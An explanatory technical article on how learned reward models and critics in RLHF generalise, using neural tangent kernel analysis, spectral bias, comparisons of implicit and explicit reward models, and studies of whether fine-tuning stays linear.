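# How learned reward models and critics generalise across states in reinforcement learning from human feedback

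## Reward models, critics and the kernel account of generalisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, and sometimes other systems, on people's judgements of their output. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner has done. The rules of chess provide one, but no such rules exist for judging whether an email is tactful or a summary is faithful. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, train a neural network to predict their answers, and use the network's score as the reward. Researchers first tried the method on control problems and Atari games, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

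The reward model is the network that developers fit to the comparisons. Many RLHF systems also train a critic, a second network that takes a partial response and predicts the reward the finished response will earn. Both networks are useful only because they generalise, scoring text that nobody has labelled. Those scores can be badly off, and the errors have a structure. When training corrects a network's output at one input, its output at other inputs changes too, by amounts that depend on a function called a kernel.

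### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the pipeline into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model that has learned to continue text on questions with answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Second, they collect human comparisons of responses and use them to train the reward model. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores. In this third step the language model is called the policy. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, which it generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this pattern, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Its annotators ranked four to nine responses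 to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

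Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people made, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen response gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a deficit of 2 gives a loss of 2.13. Training therefore mostly corrects the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the comparisons don't determine a zero point for the scores.

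In practice the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Lambert writes that reward models are most commonly trained for one pass through the data, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

The policy step then maximises the score minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

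Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalised.

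### What the critic adds

A reward model gives a 500-token answer a single score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then appended to the state. The last token receives the reward model's score, and every token receives its own share of the KL penalty. A critic $V(s_t)$ estimates the expected sum of future rewards if the current policy continues from state $s_t$.

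A token's advantage is how much better the outcome is after that token than it usually is from the state where the token was chosen. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Lambert gives the example of a response that ends with a reward of 0.73. The critic's predictions climb from 0.45 near the start to 0.73 at the end, so the advantage is 0.28 at the first of these tokens and zero at the last, where the prediction equals the reward.

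Subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed return, as in that example, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the advantage. A quieter estimate uses only the next step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This is the temporal-difference error without discounting, as is standard for language models. Because it replaces the remainder of the response with the critic's prediction, it varies less from sample to sample but inherits the critic's errors. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm, commonly uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up these errors from the current token onward with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. Setting $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the one-step error, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the observed return minus the critic's prediction.

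Shen and colleagues estimate that using a critic roughly doubles the memory and compute required, since the critic has to match the policy in capacity. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average, so all the tokens in a response share one advantage.

A state is a prompt with a complete response for the reward model, and a prompt with a partial response for the critic. The two functions differ more deeply in their targets. Human comparisons don't change once collected, and the reward model normally stays frozen while the policy trains, so only the set of responses it scores changes. For the critic, both inputs and targets change during training. Suppose a response to an arithmetic question begins by setting up the sum correctly. If the policy becomes better at finishing such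 sums, the expected reward from that opening rises, and a prediction that was accurate earlier is now too low for the same text. The critic's targets usually also include its own predictions at later tokens (bootstrapping), so they shift as the critic itself changes.

### How a correction at one input reaches another

Both functions are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so one calculation covers what happens when either of them learns from an example. Write the network's output at input $x$ as $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. Suppose the target at $x$ is $y$ and the loss is half the squared error. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

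$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\big(y - f(x;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

Now look at some other input $z$. For a small step, the change in the output there is approximately the gradient at $z$ multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$f(z;\theta') - f(z;\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\, K(z,x)\,\big(y - f(x;\theta)\big), \qquad K(z,x) = \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

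The prediction at $z$ changes by the learning rate times the kernel $K$ times the error at $x$. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced $K$ under that name, usually shortened to NTK. It measures how far the predictions at $x$ and $z$ depend on the same weights in the same way. When $z = x$, $K$ is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, and a small enough step moves the prediction at $x$ towards its target. At other inputs, the prediction at $z$ moves almost as far as the one at $x$ if $K$ is large, barely changes if $K$ is near zero, and moves in the opposite direction if $K$ is negative.

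The formula does not include the correct value at $z$. The step generalises if the value at $z$ should change with the value at $x$. Otherwise it introduces an error at $z$, which remains unless training later visits $z$ or another state that has a nonzero kernel value with $z$.

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, give the same rule for a state-action value function. The error term becomes the gap between the current value and a bootstrapped target. If the kernel is written as a matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair, its off-diagonal entries measure how much an update at one pair changes the value at another, which they call cross-talk and others call interference. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the slope of the logistic loss replaces the squared-error term, and each comparison updates the rewards of two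 responses at once. The kernel still determines how those updates affect the rewards of other responses.

### Fast patterns and slow ones

Over many steps the effects of different training inputs overlap, and following them one at a time becomes hopeless. Linear algebra offers a way out. Collect the errors at all the training inputs into one vector $e$, and the kernel values between them into a symmetric matrix $K$. If the kernel stays constant and the steps are small, the errors follow

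$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta K e.$$

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, patterns of error that the matrix stretches without mixing them. Write $c_i$ for the amount of pattern $i$ in the error and $\lambda_i$ for its eigenvalue, the factor of stretching. Each pattern then follows its own equation, $dc_i/dt = -\eta\lambda_i c_i$, with the solution

$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}.$$

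Training removes error patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and those with small eigenvalues slowly, and it never removes a pattern whose eigenvalue is zero. The kernel extends each pattern on the training inputs to an eigenfunction defined on all inputs, so the same rates also shape predictions on text outside the training data.

For example, suppose response A has the label 1, response B has the label 0, and response C has no label. The kernel of each response with itself is 1. A and B are very similar under the kernel, with $K(A,B) = 0.9$, and C is slightly closer to B than to A, with $K(C,B) = 0.9$ and $K(C,A) = 0.8$. The network initially predicts zero for every response, and each training step uses both A and B, with a learning rate of 0.01.

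The matrix for A and B has a shared pattern, in which both predictions move together, and a contrast pattern, in which they move in opposite directions. Their eigenvalues are $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ respectively. The initial errors, 1 at A and 0 at B, contain equal amounts of the two patterns. The shared part decays as $e^{-0.019t}$ and falls to one per cent of its starting size in about 240 steps, while the contrast part decays as $e^{-0.001t}$ and takes about 4,600 steps to fall that far.

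| Steps | Prediction at A (label 1) | Prediction at B (label 0) | Prediction at C (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The prediction for B was exactly right at the start, but training made it worse before making it better, because correcting the prediction for A also raised the one for B. After 200 steps, the network has nearly learned the average of the two labels but little of the difference between them. C was not in the training data, but its prediction rises and then falls with B's. Stopping at 200 steps would leave the prediction for C about 0.4 above its eventual value, because the network would not yet have learned the difference between A and B.

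Eigenvalues from a real network can lie further apart than this. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for a network 10,000 units wide on a batch of 512 images of handwritten digits, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern for the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across the images. With a learning rate of 1, the decay formula leaves about 1 per cent of that pattern's error after 100 steps, but 90 per cent of the second's and 92 per cent of the third's. The network therefore learns the general level of its output much sooner than the differences between digits.

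This ordering is called spectral bias when the patterns learned quickly are the smooth ones. A function has low frequency if it changes gradually across inputs and high frequency if it swings up and down over short distances. In ordinary networks the kernel's eigenvalues shrink as frequency rises, so training fits the smooth part of a target first. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training fits the target's components along the kernel's eigenfunctions separately, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and showed that simpler patterns are easier to learn when the data is spread evenly over a sphere. For functions of one variable, the time needed to learn a frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, according to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), so a wave with ten times the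 frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn.

Experiments agree with the theory on the order in which networks learn frequencies. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on sums of sine waves fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had up to ten times the amplitude. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) also found the bias in larger, modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall but lower them near the examples of each class, so a smoother function is not better everywhere.

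None of these experiments used a reward model, and text has no obvious axis along which to measure frequency, but the definition through the kernel still applies. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) states the bias in that general form, as faster decay of the error on the low-frequency eigenfunctions of a suitable operator. A reward model would be slow to learn to distinguish responses whose gradients are nearly the same. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit are plausibly such a pair, though this would have to be measured for a given network.

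Training for a single pass through the comparisons can act as early stopping. Jacot and colleagues use their decomposition to motivate early stopping, since patterns with small eigenvalues are learned slowly and are typically noisier, and a network that stops in time never fits them. This helps when those patterns reflect annotators' mistakes. But if they contain the difference between a right answer and a nearly right one, stopping early leaves a systematic error, and the training loss alone may not be enough to tell which has happened.

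The patterns also depend on the data, because the matrix includes each training input as often as it occurs. Adding ten copies of one kind of response to the training set makes errors on it shrink faster. The same network can therefore learn a pattern quickly on one collection of text and slowly on another.

### Fixed kernels and feature learning

For one small step, the single-step formula holds for any smooth network, with the kernel computed from the current weights. The exponential decay also requires the kernel to stay constant throughout training, because it uses one set of eigenvalues for the whole run. But the kernel depends on the weights, which training changes.

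Very wide networks meet the condition. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers grow towards infinite width, the kernel at the random starting point approaches a definite limit and stays there during training. With so many units, the network can fit the data even though each unit changes only slightly. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), training a sufficiently wide network follows the corresponding kernel method closely enough that the generalisation errors are also close. This fixed-kernel regime is also called "lazy" training, because the network stays close to where it started.

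The experiments of Jacot and colleagues also show that the kernel account holds less well for narrower networks. They trained four-layer networks for 200 steps on a simple function. At a width of 10,000 the kernel barely changed, while at 500 it visibly grew. On the digit images, narrower networks deviated more from the straight path the theory predicts, and they also seemed to converge faster than wide ones. Jacot and colleagues suggest that the networks converge faster because the kernel grows, since multiplying a kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor.

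Growth of this kind changes only how fast the network learns each pattern. When feature learning occurs, the network's internal representation changes, and the patterns change with it. Inputs that once shared a large kernel value can end up with a smaller one, or the reverse. In the example above, suppose training lowered $K(A,B)$ from 0.9 to 0.5. The eigenvalue of the contrast would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the network would learn the difference between A and B five times as fast as a calculation with the original, fixed kernel would predict.

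The theorem of Jacot and colleagues concerns fully connected networks that start from random weights, whereas reward models and critics in RLHF usually start from a trained language model. Pretraining has already shaped their kernels, so a formula for random networks does not directly apply to them. One could still compute the kernel from the pretrained weights and hope that fine-tuning changes it little, but the accuracy of that approximation has to be tested for each model. The theory is safer to use for working out which predictions a given update will change than for forecasting an entire training run from the initial eigenvalues.

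### The policy that the reward model produces

The kernel describes how errors come to be where they are. How much they cost depends on how often the policy writes the responses in question, and for the KL-penalised objective that has an exact answer. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

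$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, the reference distribution tilted exponentially by the reward. Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to a constant for each prompt, but this does not affect $\pi^*$ because the constant cancels against $Z(x)$.

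Optimisation tilts the policy towards responses with high learned scores, whatever their true quality, so the reward model receives more of the responses it already rates highly, including those it overrates. Its scores therefore help determine which responses it is tested on.

The exponential makes this severe when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of flawed response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 1 while scoring everything else at 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy writes it about 1.5 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share is 69 per cent. A test on 1,000 responses from the reference model would most likely contain no example of the flaw, so the measured accuracy would be almost no use for predicting how the trained policy behaves. This is how overoptimisation arises, in which the learned score keeps rising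 while true quality falls.

Real training stops short of the formula's optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps and PPO discourages large changes in any one update. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, and that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch them off. An automatic checker also has flaws, but it does not interpolate between labelled examples as a reward model does. With a learned reward, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the formula's optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce, however low their original probability.

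## How one preference comparison changes the scores of unseen responses

The formula for the optimal policy gives a policy for every reward. Solved for the reward instead, it gives a reward for every policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt, so a language model can serve as a reward model. A response scores highly if the language model is more likely to write it than the reference model is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy by fitting these implicit scores to human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

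Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the implicit reward model with the explicit one, which puts a linear head on the language model's hidden representation. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, differing only in how they compute the score. Yet earlier studies had found that the implicit reward model ranks new responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues traced this gap to how an update on one pair of responses changes the scores of others.

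### One step on one comparison

Suppose an annotator prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$. Let $g = \sigma\big(r(y^-) - r(y^+)\big)$ be the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite choice. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of any other response $z$, to the same prompt or a different one, by approximately

$$\Delta r(z) \approx \eta\, g\, \big[K(z,y^+) - K(z,y^-)\big].$$

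This is the single-step rule for the neural tangent kernel, applied to the two responses with opposite signs. The score of $z$ rises if $z$ has a larger kernel value with the preferred response than with the rejected one.

Under plain gradient descent, the factor $g$ makes a wrong label have the most effect on pairs that the model had ranked correctly by the widest margin. If the better response already scores 4 higher, a correct label gives $g = 0.018$ and the step hardly changes anything. If the annotator mislabels the same pair, $g$ is 0.982 and the step is about 55 times as large.

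To find the kernel of the explicit model, Razin and colleagues freeze the hidden representations $h$ and train only the head $u$. The score is $r = u \cdot h$, and its gradient with respect to the head is $h$ itself. The kernel is therefore the inner product of two hidden representations, and the change in score is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(z) = \eta\, g\; h_z \cdot (h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}).$$

The equation is exact because the score is linear in the head. The wording of $z$ affects the change in its score only through $h_z$, so a response that shares no tokens with the preferred one still gains if the language model represents the two alike. The subtraction cancels any feature that the preferred and rejected responses have in equal amounts, so the comparison adds no weight to that feature.

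### Correctness and length

Suppose a reward model's hidden representation of a response has two features, (correctness, length), where correctness is 0 or 1 and length runs from 0 for short to 2 for long. The head's weights start at (0, 0), and the learning rate is 1. An annotator prefers a correct answer of medium length, (1, 1), to a wrong short one, (0, 0).

Both scores are zero at first, so $g = 0.5$. The difference between the features is (1, 1), and the head becomes (0.5, 0.5). The annotator may have cared only about correctness, but the weight on length increases by the same amount. If the annotator had clicked the wrong response, the head would have become (−0.5, −0.5).

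| Response | Features | Score after the right label | Score after the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short (in the comparison) | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct, medium (in the comparison) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Correct, short (unseen) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, long (unseen) | (0, 2) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Correct, long (unseen) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

After training on the right label, the wrong long answer scores 0.5 higher than the correct short one, so the model gives it a 62 per cent probability of being preferred. Each further training step on the same comparison adds equal amounts to the two weights, which widens the gap. The pattern (1, −1), which trades correctness against length, has eigenvalue zero for this dataset, so training never corrects it.

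The flipped label lowers the score of every correct response by half a point relative to a wrong response of the same length, including responses that nobody labelled. It also happens to put the correct short answer above the wrong long one, because the model now penalises length. On a test set made of such pairs, the labelling error would look like an improvement.

Later comparisons change only the weights on features in which their two responses differ. Suppose that, after the mistake, an annotator correctly prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0). The preferred answer scores 0.5 lower, so $g = 0.62$, and the head becomes (0.12, −0.5). The weight on correctness is positive again, but the penalty on length will stay the same until the data include a pair of unequal length. A correct long answer still scores −0.88, below a wrong short one.

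Training gives weight to any property that is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. This happens even though real hidden representations have thousands of dimensions, none of them labelled "length". Reward models do show measurable biases towards length and style.

### What changes when the score is a token probability

For the implicit model, Razin and colleagues again freeze the hidden representations and train the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the hidden representation of the text so far is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the kernel becomes a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $z$ and one from the training response:

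$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(z) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^+)\, h_{z_{<k}}\!\cdot h_{y^+_{<l}} - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y^-)\, h_{z_{<k}}\!\cdot h_{y^-_{<l}} \Big].$$

Here $h_{z_{<k}}$ is the hidden representation just before the $k$-th token of $z$, with the prompt included. The new element is the coefficient

$$\rho_{kl}(y) = \mathbf{1}[z_k = y_l] - \pi(z_k \mid y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid z_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v\mid z_{<k})\,\pi(v\mid y_{<l}),$$

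which always lies between −2 and 2. If the two tokens are the same, it is positive, and similar contexts raise the score of $z$ just as they do in the explicit model. If the tokens differ, it can be negative, and it is most likely to be negative when each token would have been probable in the other's place. Synonyms fit that description.

Suppose a language model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, and it answers "yes" with probability 0.4, "sure" with 0.3, "no" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1. An annotator prefers "yes" to "no". The training step raises the logit of "yes" by one unit, lowers the logit of "no" by one unit, and leaves the other two unchanged. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, every log-probability also falls by $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ units, to first order. The score of "yes" therefore rises by 0.8 and that of "no" falls by 1.2, while "sure" and "never"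 both fall by 0.2. The comparison lowers the score of "sure" even though it means the same as "yes", and does not separate it from "never".

Razin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Their main assumptions are that the hidden representations are frozen, every training response is a single token, and both reward models can rank every training pair correctly. They also require that the learning rate is sufficiently small and that the implicit model starts from its reference model. They then test both models on pairs of single tokens that never occurred as training responses.

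Gradient descent brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training set. On the unseen tokens, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step, however good the hidden representations are. As in the example, the gradient for an unseen token's row is zero, so the gap between two unseen tokens stays at its initial value of zero. The accuracy measure counts this tie as half right.

The explicit model's head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the shortest vector that scores every preferred training response at least 1 above its rejected partner. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that this separator ranks correctly. That could be all of them or none, depending on the language model's representations, so the theorem guarantees that the implicit model fails but not that the explicit model succeeds.

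Its scope is also narrow because longer responses nearly always share some tokens with the training data. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test on statements from the Persona dataset, with 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and two versions of Llama-3.2), this time updating all the weights. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly"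 and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models' accuracy was only 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on test prompts.

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, and the theorem's tie at 0.5 doesn't explain it, but the wording of the responses may. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My". In the training set, two of the four disagreeing responses also begin with "My", and none of the agreeing ones do. An implicit model that learned to make "My" less likely as an opening would therefore lower the scores of the agreeing paraphrases, which should score higher. This explanation fits the claim that implicit models rely on tokens, but it also suggests that the near-total reversal depends on these particular sentences and that other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 0.5.

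The larger experiments used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families. In one setting, Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat. They tested a change of tokens with the same meaning by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, and they tested a change of subject on mathematics and code. In the other setting, they trained on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. They then tested a change of tokens on the mathematics part of the RewardBench benchmark, and a change of subject on chat and code.

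| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Changed tokens | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Changed subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Changed tokens | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

*Accuracy in ranking pairs of responses, averaged over language models and test sets, from Razin and colleagues.*

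The explicit models do better whenever only the tokens change, and in the mathematics setting the implicit models' accuracy drops almost to chance. The chat results are more mixed. Paraphrase and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 9 points and the implicit models' by only 4, although the implicit models started lower. Hidden representations evidently don't separate meaning from wording completely. After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points better than the explicit models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain that result, but they expect that factors besides token cues contribute to it.

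Razin and colleagues rule out several other explanations for the gap, including the popular idea that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that, for the model to rank correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$, its probability of writing a correct response need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Any positive margin is enough for a correct ranking, so this factor can be very close to 1.

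They also trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit model, but did not generate a single valid cycle. In the chat and mathematics settings, the gap remained both when they removed the reference model from the implicit score and when they trained explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens.

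A generative reward model puts the response into a prompt that asks the language model whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like explicit reward models, these models generalised to paraphrases, even though their score is also a token probability. Generalisation therefore seems to depend on whether the response's tokens are part of the network's input or are outputs whose probabilities training adjusts.

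### Does fine-tuning leave the kernel fixed?

Freezing the hidden representations makes the explicit model's kernel constant by construction. Developers usually train the whole network, which adds a second term:

$$K(z,y) = h_z \cdot h_y + \big(J_z^\top u\big)\cdot\big(J_y^\top u\big),$$

where $J_z$ is the derivative of $h_z$ with respect to the weights below the head. If the head starts at zero, the second term is zero at the first step and appears once the head has moved, and the representations in the first term change as well. The initial kernel can therefore forecast a whole training run only if these changes stay small.

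*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence that they can. It defines fine-tuning as showing kernel behaviour if a first-order expansion in the weights predicts how the output changes and the gradients stay about the same as before training. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and compared the result with regression on the pretrained network's kernel.

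The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of them fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 64 examples per label, the kernel reached 89.2 per cent on the sentiment task SST-2, against 89.7 per cent for fine-tuning. It did much worse than fine-tuning on TREC, which involves classifying questions (77.8 against 93.2 per cent), and on SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another (65.5 against 77.3 per cent).

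The criteria were lenient. A linearised model passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues say they set the thresholds by hand.

The successes also depended on a condition that reward models do not meet. Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a blank for the model to fill in, so pretraining had already almost solved it. When they put a new classification head on the network instead, the kernel scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. Their theory requires the slope of the loss at the start of fine-tuning to vanish as the network grows wider, which they note is impossible with a randomly initialised head. The theorem therefore does not cover explicit reward models, which have such a head. It does not cover implicit ones either, because they start with a score of zero for every response, so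 the slope of the loss starts at one half however wide the network is.

The optimiser matters too. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Early in training, Adam behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component, and for that method Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel:

$$K_{\mathrm{sign}}(z,x) = \nabla f(z)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big).$$

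This kernel is not symmetric, so training on $x$ can change $z$ more than training on $z$ changes $x$. The update also depends only on the sign of the error at $x$, not its size. With one comparison per step, a wrong label on an easy pair would then produce no larger an update than a correct one, and the factor of 55 would disappear. In a larger batch, the factor still matters because it determines how much each pair contributes to the combined gradient.

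More recent work has mostly assumed a fixed kernel without testing that assumption again. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) derives its kernels by assuming wide, randomly initialised layers, and relies on earlier observations for pretrained layers. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linear approximation and cites earlier experiments to support it. Both papers study low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

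In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning is not automatically linear, but that developers can make it more so by penalising distance from the pretrained weights, with strength $\lambda$. They tested this by training RoBERTa-base with LoRA and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation. On SST-2, the divergence was 0.54 without the penalty, 0.43 with $\lambda = 10$ and 0.32 with $\lambda = 50$, and accuracy was 91.6, 91.2 and 89.3 per cent respectively. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence fell from 0.21 to 0.11, though not steadily, and the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 5 points.

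These figures support a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. At the strengths that preserved accuracy, the penalty removed only about a fifth of the divergence on SST-2 and a third on CoLA. The theoretical bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues on the gap between the two models also grows with training time, so it provides little information about long runs.

All of these measurements concern classification, and none of these researchers tracked a reward model's kernel while it learned from preferences. Razin and colleagues provide indirect support: they derived their predictions for frozen representations, but still found the predicted ordering on paraphrases after training every weight. Their result is evidence about the direction in which comparisons push unseen scores, but not about how much those scores change after thousands of updates.

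### The layout of the comparisons

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, explain generalisation by looking at which responses annotators compare with which, rather than by following gradient descent. They consider classical bounds on generalisation error mostly too loose to be useful for deep networks. They treat every possible response as a node in a graph. A human comparison joins two nodes and carries noisy information about the gap between their rewards. A second kind of edge joins responses whose rewards the pretrained model already links, for instance because they mean similar things. Qiu and colleagues call this graph an induced Bayesian network and use it to work out how uncertain one response's reward remains when another's is known.

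Suppose annotators have compared response A with B and B with C. The estimated score gap between A and C then carries the noise of both comparisons, and if the errors are independent, their variances add. A second, separate chain of comparisons between A and C would reduce the uncertainty. By this reasoning, two datasets of equal size can produce reward models of different quality because their comparisons connect the responses differently.

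Qiu and colleagues apply the idea to how developers generate responses. In the usual method, which they call chain-based, the language model writes each response independently. In their tree-based method, it writes a first segment, continues it in several ways, and then branches each continuation in the same way until the responses are complete. Annotators compare complete paths through the tree, many of which share a beginning. According to the theory, this can reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to the order of $\log n / \log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. That factor grows slowly, rising by about 27 per cent between 10,000 and a million comparisons. On three language tasks, the tree-based method won an average of 65 per cent of comparisons against the baselines.

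The kernel provides another possible reason for that result. When two responses begin the same way, much of their hidden representation may be the same, so the difference $h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}$ mainly reflects the part where they diverge. Irrelevant properties then get less credit, as length would have if the annotator in the earlier example had compared two answers of equal length. The effect can't apply to every pair, because in a tree that splits in two at each level, about half of randomly drawn pairs differ in the first segment. A higher win rate does not show which of the two mechanisms produced it.

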